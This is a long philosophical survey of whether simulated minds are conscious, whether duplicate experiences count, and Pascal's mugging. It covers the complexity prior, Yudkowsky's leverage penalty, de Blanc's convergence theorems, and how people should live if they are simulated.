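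Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what a simulation would need to have in common with a brain. On their account, the machine's own states must affect one another as the brain's do, including in situations that never arise. It isn't enough that an observer can interpret the machine's states as standing for the brain's.

Their example is a system with two memory cells, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x differs from u and 0 if they match. An observer sees only the output, x. A machine with two registers that update in this way has the right structure, since forcing the y register to 1 makes x equal 1 at the next step. A table that lists the correct output for every history of inputs behaves identically, but it has no y to force. A long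 chain of components, each used only once, can also give the same outputs for a fixed number of steps, but no single component serves as y throughout.

If experience depends on this kind of internal structure, anything with that structure has the experience, whatever it is made of and whether or not people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They show that a critic must name something the simulation lacks, but not that experience depends on such structure.

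Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation is a description of a physical process, rather than a physical process itself. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they count as 0s and 1s only because somebody with experiences has divided them up that way. On this view, since the description requires a conscious mind, it cannot produce one. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical makeup, but never because of its program.

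Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend this view in *From Maps to Metabolism* and trace it to Searle, among others. They also reply to philosophers who hold that computation is a real feature of physical mechanisms. They argue that the physical facts do not settle which states to count or where the system ends, so an observer still has to choose. Kanai and Ma try to remove that choice by counting only distinctions that make a causal difference within the system. But they leave open which level of detail is right, so the objection is only partly answered.

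Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further and put the probability that an AI is conscious at about zero. They note that a perfect simulation of a kidney filters no blood. They hold that a subject of experience must be a living thing that continually produces its own parts and boundary, which a program running on ready-made hardware does not do. This conclusion rests on a metaphysical theory in which experience is fundamental and living bodies are its outward appearance. Someone who doubts that theory will find the kidney example no more persuasive than the storm example.

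### What doubt about consciousness does to the sum

Doubt about whether the hostages would have experiences adds one more factor to the mugger's sum: the probability that they would, given that the rest of his story is true. People can reasonably disagree about this factor by a wide margin. When Chandaria and colleagues applied their method to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions they put in. (They warn that this shows how sensitive the method is, and is not an established range.)

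Suppose the victim multiplies the expected deaths by 0.01 to allow for doubt about whether simulated people count. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a threat to 10⁵⁰ people falls from 10⁻²² expected deaths to 10⁻²⁴, which is negligible either way. For a threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people, the discount makes practically no difference, because a hundredth of 3↑↑↑↑3 is still practically 3↑↑↑↑3. Changing the factor to "about zero" would help only if that meant something like one divided by 3↑↑↑↑3, and nobody could be that sure of a theory of consciousness.

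The doubt should also shrink once the victim supposes that the rest of the mugger's story is true. The victim knows that they have experiences, so if they are a pure sim, programs can have experiences, at least on the outside world's computers. Someone who thinks this very unlikely should therefore assign a low probability to being a pure sim, which makes it less likely that they are simulated at all. But they should not then apply the same doubt in full to the hostages, because that would count it twice. The doubt applies in full only if the victim is a biosim, with a living brain outside the simulation.

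The mugger could also avoid the dispute by threatening living people instead of simulated ones. A world with unlimited room for computers might also have unlimited room for living bodies, and these could be made of whatever material Searle or Bekkers and Ciaunica require.

### One experience or two

Even if the hostages would have experiences, many of them might have exactly the same ones. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. This differs from the question in the Dr Evil case, which was how confident a person should be that they are the copy.

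Bostrom's first argument for Duplication is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to avoid making the copy. Torturing a person would also add no suffering if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere.

The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the cosmological data suggest. Chance processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. If Unification were true, nobody could cause a pain or pleasure that did not already exist.

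Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. The radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will misread it as 3.1, but far more will read 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. Under Unification, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 occurs exactly once, so correct readings would be no more common than mistaken ones.

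Finally, Bostrom finds it odd that events in distant galaxies should affect whether a brain has experiences. If they did, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs while surgeons swap small matching parts until all the material has changed places. He argues that if you are one of these brains, you end up on the other side without crossing the table at any moment, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, and that it makes no difference which brain we say ended up where.

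Bostrom also considers when one mind becomes two. He imagines dividing each wire lengthwise in a computer that is running a conscious program. Drawing an imaginary line along a wire changes nothing, because current could still cross the line to get round a blockage. Once an insulating sheet replaces the line, the two halves would behave differently if they received different inputs. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears at this step, since moving the halves apart afterwards adds nothing important. The mugger therefore can't increase the number of his hostages merely by running them on thicker wires.

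Bostrom argues that there can be a fractional number of experiences if the insulation lets signals through at random. Counting experiences in fractions doesn't weaken the mugger's argument any more than the victim's doubts about consciousness do.

These arguments make a good case, especially for pain, that two brains have two experiences. But it does not follow that the second matters as much as the first.

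### Whether a second copy adds value

In the 2007 discussion of the mugger's threat, one commenter reported Michael Vassar's suggestion that any number of identical lives should have the same value as one. Someone could accept both this and Duplication by holding that the extra experiences exist but add no value.

Wei Dai gives the idea some support in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He imagines 100 identical simulations of our world, running on separate computers, that will stay in step until the end of the universe. Their owners are nearly out of money. They can either shut down 99 simulations and keep one for certain, or take a gamble that has a 1% chance of saving all 100 and otherwise loses them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, so a utilitarian who adds up the value of each life separately should be indifferent. Wei Dai would rather keep one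 for certain and expects most people would agree.

One commenter attributed this preference to ordinary caution about risk. Another observed that people avoid risks with money because their last hundred dollars are worth less to them than their first. Applying the same caution to copies therefore assumes that later copies are worth less. A third commenter thought the intuition was unreliable because it evolved where nobody could be copied. This commenter found indifference more reasonable if somebody else was certain to keep running another 50 simulations of our world.

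The example supports Vassar's rule better for survival than for suffering. When 99 simulations stop, nobody in them feels anything, and everyone's life continues in the one that remains. The mugger threatens to kill every copy. If he tortured them first, Bostrom's argument about copying a brain in pain would apply directly. One commenter was willing to say that two synchronized copies under torture are one individual in two places, so the second copy makes matters no worse. Wei Dai asks what should happen when copies are not fully independent or not quite identical, but offers no general rule.

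Some positions fall between counting copies in full and counting them once, but they protect the mugger's victim only if they set an upper limit on the copies' total value. If each further copy counts half as much as the one before, any number of copies is worth less than two lives. If their value instead grows with the logarithm of their number, a thousand copies are worth only three times as much as ten, but the total has no limit. Taking the logarithm of 3↑↑↑↑3 removes only about one layer from its tower of threes, so the result is still far too large to be offset by any probability the victim could reasonably assign.

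### How many different people there could be

A human brain can be in only a finite number of states, which limits how many of the hostages can be different from one another. One of Yudkowsky's readers used this as a reply to the mugger, estimating that a brain has around 10¹⁰ neurons. If each neuron is either firing or not, the brain has 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ possible states, a number with about three billion digits.

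That is a simplification, but a much more generous estimate leads to the same conclusion. By the formula that Vazza used for the Earth, a region with the mass and size of a brain can hold at most about 2.7 × 10⁴² bits. Suppose that its state could change 10⁴⁴ times a second for 50 years. The number of possible lives, counted as sequences of states, would be less than

10 to the power of 10⁹⁶.

This number is smaller than a googolplex, which is smaller than a tower of five threes. The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, is a tower with vastly more layers. Nearly all of his hostages must therefore be exact copies of one another or have minds far larger than ours.

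The commenter who reported Vassar's rule thought it could solve the problem for this reason. The rule does limit the stakes, but the limit is too high. The mugger could threaten to create and kill one example of every possible human life. The complexity prior would make that threat negligible only if the mugger's story took more than 10⁹⁶ bits to specify.

Many of those lives would differ only in the position of a few atoms, and the victim might treat them as copies too. But even a very coarse way of telling lives apart leaves a great many. Suppose each day of a life is described by the answer to one yes-or-no question, and two lives count as different only if at least one answer differs. Over 50 years, that allows 2 to the power of 18,250 lives, or about 10⁵⁴⁹⁴. A 1,000-bit story has a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the threat is still overwhelming if the other factors are not extremely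 small. A 20,000-bit story would be improbable enough to offset it, so under this way of counting, the argument again depends on how complicated the mugger's claim is.

Vassar's rule would remove the threat altogether if it counted each life once across all of an infinite universe, because every hostage would already have a copy somewhere and creating or killing more would change nothing. But the same would be true of any victim of any crime, which is much like Bostrom's objection to Unification.

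The victim also has to be very sure of the rule. Suppose they are 99% confident that identical lives count once and give 1% to the view that each counts in full. If they weigh moral views by their probability, as they weigh other uncertain claims, the threat is still worth a hundredth of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. (Whether people should weigh moral views in this way is disputed, since it requires a common scale of value for views that disagree about value.)

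### The mugger's other answers

The mugger may reply that he never said his hostages were human. A memory of b bits has 2 to the power of b states, so if 3↑↑↑↑3 minds are all different, nearly all of them need a memory whose size in bits is itself an enormous tower of threes. The reader who raised the finite-states argument doubted that we have any reason to care about such minds, because human values are complicated and it might take a very long description to pick out gigantic minds that we would value. Another reader answered that a short description could be enough. It would only have to specify humanity and give it access to an unlimited computer, and our descendants could then grow into minds large enough to draw up the list of minds to value. This answers the worry about length but does not show that we, as we are now, should care about everything on that list.

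He could also threaten to keep a single person alive and in discomfort for 3↑↑↑3 years. If the victim's brain never grew, it would eventually run out of new states, and nearly all of those years would repeat earlier experiences. Someone who counts identical lives only once would have to decide whether repeated pain within one life also counts only once. That view is harder to accept, because the victim would still be suffering each time.

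Wei Dai proposed another way to limit the total, by giving people less weight the more information it takes to describe them. If a person's weight halves with each extra bit, as in the complexity prior, the combined weight of all possible people is finite, however many the mugger creates. Another commenter asked why this would be the right way to value people. The rule would make a person's suffering matter less because describing them takes more information, which seems a poor reason.

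Some readers tried to avoid all these disputes by changing the threat. The mugger would "create 3^^^^3 units of disutility according to your utility function" instead of killing 3↑↑↑↑3 people. A utility function supplies the values in an expected-utility sum, so those values already include the victim's doubts about consciousness and copies. The mugger promises enough of whatever the victim thinks is bad to reach the total.

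One commenter asked what such a unit is and how there could be so many of them. The question is fair, because the new wording assumes that some possible event would be that bad. If the victim's values have an upper limit, no mugger, however powerful, can cause such an event. If their values have no limit, the mugger doesn't need to know whether they care about copies, larger minds or something else. Most people have never had to decide whether their values have a limit, and a victim who thinks there is even a small chance that theirs have none again faces a small probability of an enormous loss.

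## The mugger who opens the sky

Someone whose values have no limit could still refuse the mugger if the probability of his story fell as fast as the number of victims rose. The complexity prior does not make it fall that fast, but the leverage penalty, which Hanson suggested in the discussion of *Pascal’s Mugging*, would. It divides the probability of a hypothesis by the number of people whom, according to that hypothesis, one person can affect. His sequel of 2013, *Pascal’s Muggle*, tries the penalty out on a mugger who can work miracles. (In the Harry Potter novels, a muggle is a person without magic.)

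### Counting who has power over whom

Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he first thought Hanson's suggestion was an arbitrary discount on stories in which many people get hurt. He then saw that it followed from counting, because 3↑↑↑↑3 people cannot all have sole control over one another.

The sequel makes the count more exact. Yudkowsky assumes that at most ten people share responsibility for an event, and that at most ten such events settle one person's fate. Each person then depends on at most 10 × 10 = 100 deciders, so a finite world of n people contains at most 100n decider-dependant pairs. Someone with power over X people is the decider in X of those pairs, so at most 100n/X people can have that much power. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is therefore at most 100/X. In a world of a trillion people, no more than 100,000 could each decide the fate of a billion.

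The leverage penalty is hard to fault for a person chosen at random, but the listener in the alley already knows a good deal about who he is. In 2007, one commenter had the mugger add that all his hostages would know they were hostages. If the story is true, the listener can then be certain that he isn't one of them, and the complexity prior still gives the story a probability far larger than one in 3↑↑↑↑3. Another comment observed that avoiding this result would require accepting the reasoning of the Doomsday argument, which ignores what people already know about who they are. Bostrom's bland indifference principle is a much weaker assumption, so someone can accept the simulation argument and reject the leverage penalty.

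### A miracle that is not enough

In Yudkowsky's story, a shabbily dressed man offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) for five dollars. The listener applies the penalty, puts the chance that the offer is real at about one in a googolplex, and keeps his money. The man's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in their folds, and a gap opens in the sky, showing him at a keyboard beside a green button that will save everyone. People in the next street scream, evidently seeing it too, but the listener still refuses to pay.

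Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. Raising a hypothesis from odds of one in a googolplex to even odds takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Yudkowsky estimates that about a million bits a second get through the early stages of human vision, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century.

One bit of data can provide more than one bit of evidence if every rival hypothesis made it very unlikely. The chance of error limits how much evidence it can provide. Yudkowsky assumes that each signal has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, so no signal can favour a hypothesis by more than about a trillion to one. On those figures, a century of perfect evidence could multiply the odds by at most about 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁶. Yudkowsky's own ceiling is higher, at 10 to the power of 10²⁶. Dividing a googolplex by either number leaves practically a googolplex. The listener can therefore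 accept that the man runs the world, and watch him rearrange the planets, without ever coming to believe that the button saves a googolplex of people.

A few days later the listener, who is a physicist, hears from a colleague who has explained dark energy. Her equations are simple and fit all the telescope data. But they also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run enough computations to create a googolplex of people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so the listener rejects the equations because they give people alive now power over a googolplex of lives. She suggests that the equations might be right and her own actions might somehow have no net effect on that future. He answers that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence could hardly be below one part in ten trillion, and a ten-trillionth of a googolplex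 is still practically a googolplex.

The second story is a stronger objection to the penalty than the first, because a man who wants money may be lying even if he looks impressive, while nobody gains anything by making up the equations. A listener who applied the penalty would reject any theory of physics, however well tested, if it allowed for enough descendants.

A commenter on the sequel asked about bystanders. They haven't been offered the deal, so perhaps they can believe the mugger, but any bystander who steps forward to pay would then have to stop believing. The counting argument avoids this absurd result if it also covers witnesses. Only a few people out of a googolplex could be within earshot of such an event, so a bystander's position is almost as improbable as the listener's.

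### Ordinary stakes and the mugger's stakes

The penalty causes little trouble for numbers that fit inside our own universe. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that a civilization spreading from Earth could live 10⁸⁰ centuries in total, and that the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far decide whether it will. The chance that a randomly chosen century of life belongs to one of them is 10¹¹/10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁹, and allowing for shared responsibility raises this to around 10⁻⁶⁸. Since 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, it takes 226 bits of evidence to reach even odds.

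Evidence strong enough to overcome a very low prior probability is easy to get. Anyone who tosses a coin 226 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence whose prior probability was about 10⁻⁶⁸. Similarly, someone can tell that they live on the early Earth by looking around the room, provided that only people on the early Earth see rooms like it.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that, under the penalty, we would start out thinking humanity has perhaps one chance in a trillion of doing anything about global warming, because so many future people would benefit. But by the same arithmetic, overcoming those odds takes only about 40 bits of evidence, and what we know about the date and the climate supplies far more.

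The penalty need not make the listener ignore the torn sky either. Let the mugger promise to save N = 3↑↑↑3 people, and suppose that the spectacle is a billion times likelier if he is telling the truth than if he isn't. The expected number of lives that five dollars would save is

(1/N) × 10⁹ × N = 10⁹.

N cancels, so the result would be the same if the mugger had promised 3↑↑↑4. A listener who reasons this way weighs the offer in proportion to the evidence alone, and hands over the money though almost certain that it will do no good. Yudkowsky found this less stupid than staring at the sky and refusing, but also suspiciously clever.

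The leverage penalty also fails if it works alone. With no evidence at all, the formula above gives one life saved for five dollars, which is an excellent bargain. The listener can improve on it by offering a penny to save 1/500 as many people. The smaller promise is 500 times as probable, so he still expects to save one life. Worse, there is a separate hypothesis for each number of people, and if each adds one expected life, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. A story that takes K bits to specify and gives one person power over N others starts with a probability of roughly

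2⁻ᴷ / N.

Multiplying by N leaves 2⁻ᴷ expected lives. Under the complexity prior, these amounts add up to at most 1, so the sum converges.

The combination changes what the listener should do after the sky opens. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, his offer is worth 10⁻³⁰¹ lives before the miracle and 10⁻²⁹² after it, so the listener should keep his five dollars. Yudkowsky's figure of a billion lives leaves out the story's complexity. To offset 1,000 bits, the sight would have to be about 10³⁰¹ times more likely if the story were true than if it were false. It could hardly be, because the chance that the listener is dreaming or has gone mad is far greater than 10⁻³⁰¹.

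*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* defends a penalty exactly proportional to the promise over one that grows faster. It argues that with a faster penalty, an agent might refuse one mugging for $20 but accept 2,000 muggings for a penny each, although the total is the same. The penny offer in Yudkowsky's sequel shows that a proportional penalty has this fault as well. If every promise is worth one expected life, whatever its size, then 2,000 small promises are worth 2,000 times as much as one large promise. A listener can avoid the inconsistency by treating all the offers from one mugger as a single offer, since they are either all genuine or all false.

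### One real Earth among many simulated ones

Yudkowsky also considers what happens to the 10⁸⁰ centuries if our descendants run ancestor simulations. Suppose the experience of looking round a particular room occurs in 10²⁰ simulations for every time it occurs on the original Earth. Someone having that experience then has only about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being on the original Earth, and the expected influence of people like them falls from 10⁸⁰ centuries of life to 10⁶⁰, which is still enormous.

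The leverage penalty does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe in these simulations. Someone who thinks there are none regards experiences like theirs as extremely rare, so looking around the room gives them very strong evidence that they are on the real early Earth. If they thought there were 10²⁰ simulations, they would regard the same experiences as common and get weaker evidence from them. Either view is coherent, provided the experiences are as rare as the power they are supposed to be evidence of.

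No experience could be rare enough to single out one person in a googolplex. If the mugger is telling the truth, there are at least a googolplex of other people, and some of them will imagine a scene like this one by chance. Suppose that only one person in 10¹⁰⁰ ever does. Then 10 to the power of (10¹⁰⁰ − 100) people wrongly believe they have met such a mugger, and at most a handful are right. A commenter makes the same point with a lottery that has 3↑↑↑3 players and one winner. One player in every 3↑↑3 dresses up as a lottery official to steal identity cards. Anybody who opens the door to an official should assume he is a thief, because the thieves vastly outnumber the real official.

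This is a better argument for the penalty than the bare count of deciders, because it compares the listener only with people whose experiences match his own. Elga's indifference principle requires no more than that. But the mugger can answer that he built his hostages so that none of them ever imagines meeting a mugger, which adds only a few bits to his story. Anyone who still wants to penalize the story in proportion to the number of hostages has to return to the reasoning of the Doomsday argument.

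### A prior that gives way

Yudkowsky plans to refuse the mugger in an ordinary alley but pay if the sky opens. He would then stop defending his prior and listen carefully to what the mugger said about estimating probabilities.

His reason is that such surprises are rare when priors are well chosen. If someone gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence that favors it by ten billion to one, it is much more likely that the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a mistake or that the evidence is weaker than it looks, so they should not simply update to 10⁻⁹⁰. On this view, the rule for updating on evidence applies only while one trusts the prior.

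In the sequel, the mugger asks Yudkowsky to imagine seeing the sky torn open, and Yudkowsky admits that he would then take the story seriously. The mugger replies that no evidence can multiply the odds by more than 10 to the power of 10²⁶, so Yudkowsky must already give the story a probability of at least one in that number. Multiplying 3↑↑↑3 lives by that probability still leaves practically 3↑↑↑3 lives, so the mugger concludes that Yudkowsky should pay now. Yudkowsky refuses. He agrees that he is not being logically coherent, but says this is acceptable in a reasoner with limited computing power.

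He compares himself to someone who gives a theorem a 50% chance of following from certain axioms. A friend then suggests a lemma that obviously follows from the axioms and obviously implies the theorem. The person now gives the theorem and the lemma together a 90% chance. This is incoherent with the earlier 50%, since two claims cannot be more probable together than either is alone, but nobody would call it unreasonable.

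The comparison is not close enough. The person changes their mind about the theorem as soon as they think of the lemma. Yudkowsky has already thought of the torn sky and knows how he would react, yet he keeps his old probability until he sees it. Suppose that he gives himself one chance in a trillion of ever seeing such a thing, and would then give the mugger's story one chance in a thousand. His credence today should be at least

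10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁵,

which is vastly more than one in 3↑↑↑3. He needs no extra computing power to do this multiplication. Limited computing power explains why people hold incoherent beliefs that they haven't noticed, and it is a much weaker excuse for one that somebody has just pointed out.

### Threats that escape the count

If the mugger threatens a single listener with 3↑↑↑3 years of pain, a penalty on the number of people does nothing.

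Yudkowsky's more general version might still apply, because it can count events instead of people. The threat makes this year decisive for nearly all the other years in such a life, and a randomly chosen year would almost never be so important. But every long life has a beginning, and anyone at that stage would have to deny that much more was to come. Evidence can easily overcome the improbability of being so near the start of a trillion-year life, but no evidence could do so for a life of 3↑↑↑3 years.

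In the 2007 discussion, one commenter replaced the human hostages with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs on a factory farm outside our world. Hanson had argued that the listener's position is improbable because he could so easily have been one of the hostages. If nobody who reasons about such things could have been a pig, the pigs raise the stakes without lowering the probability. Another commenter concluded that the penalty works only if the same measure determines both how much beings matter and how likely one is to be one of them. A third imagined a threat to kill a single giant mind that mattered as much as 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and suggested that the listener should then expect to be a figment inside it.

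A reader of the sequel proposed a mugger who runs simulations of human history one after another and approaches a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion has this power over a googolplex of eyes, so it is not rare. But if most people refuse, the specks accumulate from one simulation to the next. Someone in the trillionth simulation would share their world with the specks from nearly a trillion earlier refusals, and after a googolplex of simulations everyone would be buried in dust. Since we are not buried, we would have to live extraordinarily near the start of the series, which brings back the improbability that the arrangement was meant to avoid.

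The counting argument fails if the population is infinite. Suppose people are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and person 0 decides the fate of persons 1 to 1,000, person 1 that of persons 1,001 to 2,000, and so on forever. Everyone then has power over a thousand others, and nobody's fate depends on more than one person. The same construction works with 3↑↑↑3 in place of 1,000. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* argues that a theory of rationality should not depend on whether cosmologists currently believe the universe is infinite. Yudkowsky answers that if the problem arises only in infinite cases, the concept of infinity may be at fault.

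### Sums that do not converge

A special penalty may not be necessary. A reader of the sequel pointed out that the probabilities of there being exactly 1 person, exactly 2 people and so on must add up to 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the probability of N people cannot stay above 1/N for every large N.

This is true of most numbers but not of all. A prior could give a probability of one half to 3↑↑3 people, a quarter to 3↑↑↑3, an eighth to 3↑↑↑↑3, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, yet each is far greater than one divided by the number of people. As another reader noted, the complexity prior behaves in much the same way, because it gives 3↑↑↑3 a higher probability than nearly all other numbers of similar size. It does so because 3↑↑↑3 is short to describe, and muggers naturally choose numbers of this kind.

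Peter de Blanc (2007) proved how general the difficulty is in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. In the proof, an agent faces an unknown rule that turns each input number into an output number. The agent has seen the outputs for some inputs. It gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen, and it values outputs by a computable function with no upper or lower limit. The expected utility of any input it has not tried is then undefined.

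The proof looks for rules whose value outruns their improbability:

1. List all programs in order. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the untried input. No program can calculate a function that stays ahead of B for ever.
2. From the program that produces B(x), construct a rule that agrees with everything the agent has seen and gives the untried input an output whose value, good or bad, has a size of at least B(x).
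3. De Blanc assumes a computable floor under the probabilities, so one divided by the probability of such a rule can grow only as fast as some computable function. B overtakes that function infinitely often.
4. Each time it does, probability times value has a size of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

More observations do not help, because they settle only the inputs that the agent has tried. But if the utility function is bounded, the sum always converges. A computable utility function therefore gives well-defined expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

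The theorem does not apply to the combined penalty, because the penalty removes the floor in the third step. It makes a rule's probability depend on how large a number the rule produces, and no program can work out, for every rule, how large that number might be from the rule's text. This is an advantage over the complexity prior alone, but it does not show that the penalty is correct.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no limit in either direction, no policy has a defined expected utility. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can calculate, and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. De Blanc also concedes that it is doubtful to assume the agent's utility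 depends only on what it perceives, which is like caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family.

An agent may have no best policy even when its expected utility is well defined. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should eventually take some action but always does better by waiting one more step. To guarantee a best policy, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories must have nearly the same value if they agree for long enough.

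Critics of the penalty cited the lack of convergence as an argument against it. One of them had imagined 3↑↑↑3 copies of the listener. A simulator approaches one copy and kills the others if that copy refuses to pay. If all the copies follow the same policy, it is no coincidence that one of them gets the offer, so there seems to be nothing to penalize. Others replied that a world with as many copies but only ordinary frauds is far more probable, and that a policy of paying would cost an immense number of copies in that world five dollars each for nothing.

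*more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, a follow-up by the same critic, accepts the reply but adds another case. Suppose there are (3↑↑↑3)² copies, and 3↑↑↑3 of them meet genuine simulators, each with power over 3↑↑↑3 others. Paying looks right again, until someone brings up a world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies and only frauds. The advice keeps changing with each round, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + .... The post concludes that a person who values each life equally, without limit, has no more reason to pay the mugger than to refuse him.

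The follow-up also argues that valuing every life equally is hard to reconcile with the leverage penalty. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it may bet on which. A winning bet on two people pays out twice, so someone who cares equally about everyone's winnings should accept odds of up to two to one on the larger world. Betting this way gives worlds extra weight in proportion to their population, and the leverage penalty removes that weight.

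### Beliefs fitted to decisions

The most common complaint about the penalty is that people adopt it for the wrong reason. One reader of the sequel took it to argue that we must change the probabilities because our values are fixed and unbounded and the expected-utility sums don't converge. The reader objected that probabilities are meant to describe the world, and an awkward decision is no evidence about it. The reader preferred to change the utility function or the rule that combines it with the probabilities.

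The reader tried one such rule, which judges an act by its median outcome, the result it has an even chance of matching or beating. This rule ignores the mugger, but it also ignores huge gains and losses that are likely enough to matter. It would choose a 51% chance of gaining 1 and a 49% chance of losing 3↑↑↑3 over a 51% chance of gaining nothing and a 49% chance of gaining 3↑↑↑3.

*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, a 2017 post, likewise calls the penalty a "crude hack" and relies on a policy of not paying, since paying muggers attracts more of them. The policy changes if the mugger tears open the sky, because staging such a show must cost more than five dollars, and a man who can do it has easier ways to get money. The post's position is therefore to refuse before the miracle and pay after it, while still suspecting a dream or hypnosis.

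This is a better explanation than the penalty of what most people would probably do. But as a commenter replied, without a leverage penalty the harm from attracting frauds is negligible compared with the lives at stake. The author answered that people in all the other worlds, including the simulators' worlds, face the same choice, and that not everyone can receive an offer to save so many people. The author admitted that, while working this out, they were tempted to think there was "an obvious leverage penalty here".

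Yudkowsky can defend himself by saying that Hanson's argument is about the world: too few people can hold such power, whatever anyone would like to do about muggers. He also describes a reality in which the combined penalty would be accurate. Every possible program would exist as a universe, with a share of reality that halved with every extra bit in the program, and each universe would divide its share equally among its events. Any single event in a universe with 3↑↑↑3 events would then have almost no reality. Yudkowsky calls this quantity "magical reality fluid" to mark his confusion about it. The picture shows that the two penalties are consistent with each other, but some readers dismissed it as untestable. Yudkowsky first described the problem as semi-open, then changed this to "wide-open" after a commenter objected that nobody yet had arguments strong enough to rely on the penalty,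 even if it was right.

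## Acting on what simulators might want

A mugger states his terms, but someone who thinks they may be simulated and has met no mugger can only guess what simulators would reward or punish. People who have made such guesses recommend very different ways of living.

### Living for today or carrying on as before

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, begins with the expected utility argument that even a small credence in being simulated should affect a choice whose consequences would differ in a simulation. Hanson has no direct evidence about simulators, so he guesses at their motives from the reasons people make simulations today. Some of our descendants would want to learn about history, but perhaps the vast majority of their simulations would be for entertainment.

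In Hanson's example, someone in the future asks a computer to simulate a party at the turn of the millennium, then visits it. The simulation lasts one night and contains only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the visitor gets bored, the simulation may end early. If the visitor goes for a walk, the computer may erase the guests to make room for people in the street. A guest who knew this would try to keep the party lively and see little point in saving for retirement.

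Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks the possible simulations push our decisions, on average, in the same direction. Many would end early, so people should live more for today. Distant strangers might be crude programs, like film extras who mumble "peas and carrots", so people should care less about them. It would also help to be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep famous people happy, because a simulator might be playing one of them. And if simulators like to judge the people they simulate, people should live in a way the simulators would praise.

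Some of this advice conflicts with the rest. Hanson's suggestions for being dramatic include being violent and outrageous, which a moral judge would probably punish. The same judge might also punish indifference to strangers.

Bostrom told New Scientist (2002) that anyone who changed their life because of the simulation argument "would be a mad loony". His 2003 paper argues that we should carry on as before, because the best way to learn how simulators have set up our world is to study it in the usual ways. Since we have little confidence in our understanding of such beings, guesses about what else they want should change our plans very little.

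The same paper nevertheless describes how the thought of simulators could make everyone behave well. Simulators might reward or punish the people they simulate, perhaps on moral grounds, and could even give them an afterlife. But the simulators can't be sure they aren't simulated themselves, and even a civilization at the base level can't know that it is there, so they all have the same reason to behave well. Each civilization's reason to behave well strengthens everyone else's, in what Bostrom calls a "virtuous circle".

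The circle works only if simulators judge by roughly the standards we would call moral. If they prized obedience or courage in war, the fear of judgement would spread through the levels just as well, but it would encourage different conduct. Bostrom presents the idea as speculation and does not argue that simulators hold moral standards like ours.

While Hanson was drafting the essay, Hal Finney complained to him by email that it contained 21 "if"s and depended too much on what simulators want. Hanson agreed that this was a concern, but replied that most discussions of the future have the same weakness and that we should rely on the predictions we trust most. Finney also pointed out that if our descendants are running the simulation, human history must last long enough for simulations to become common, which is a reason to expect a longer future. Hanson called this a good point.

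Such guesses can easily reverse. In another exchange with Hanson, Mark Walker considered simulators who want to study people who don't know they are simulated, and who end any world whose people find out. In that case, we should act as if we were not simulated. Hanson guessed that the simulators' real history might have included many people who thought they were simulated, so a world with too few such people could be at risk. Slate Star Codex's *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019) similarly argues that simulators have probably thought hard about whether they are simulated themselves, and would expect the people in their simulations to do the same. Someone who wanted to please the simulators would have to choose between these guesses before deciding whether to discuss the subject.

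### The risk of being switched off

Greene's warning in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* depends less on simulators' tastes. Simulations within simulations add to the load on the simulators' computers, and programmers usually stop a program whose demands grow without limit. Simulators could instead alter our world, for example by making us lose interest in simulations, but they would then learn little about how real history might have gone. Bostrom had suggested in 2001 that simulators would often end simulations that came to need a lot of computing power.

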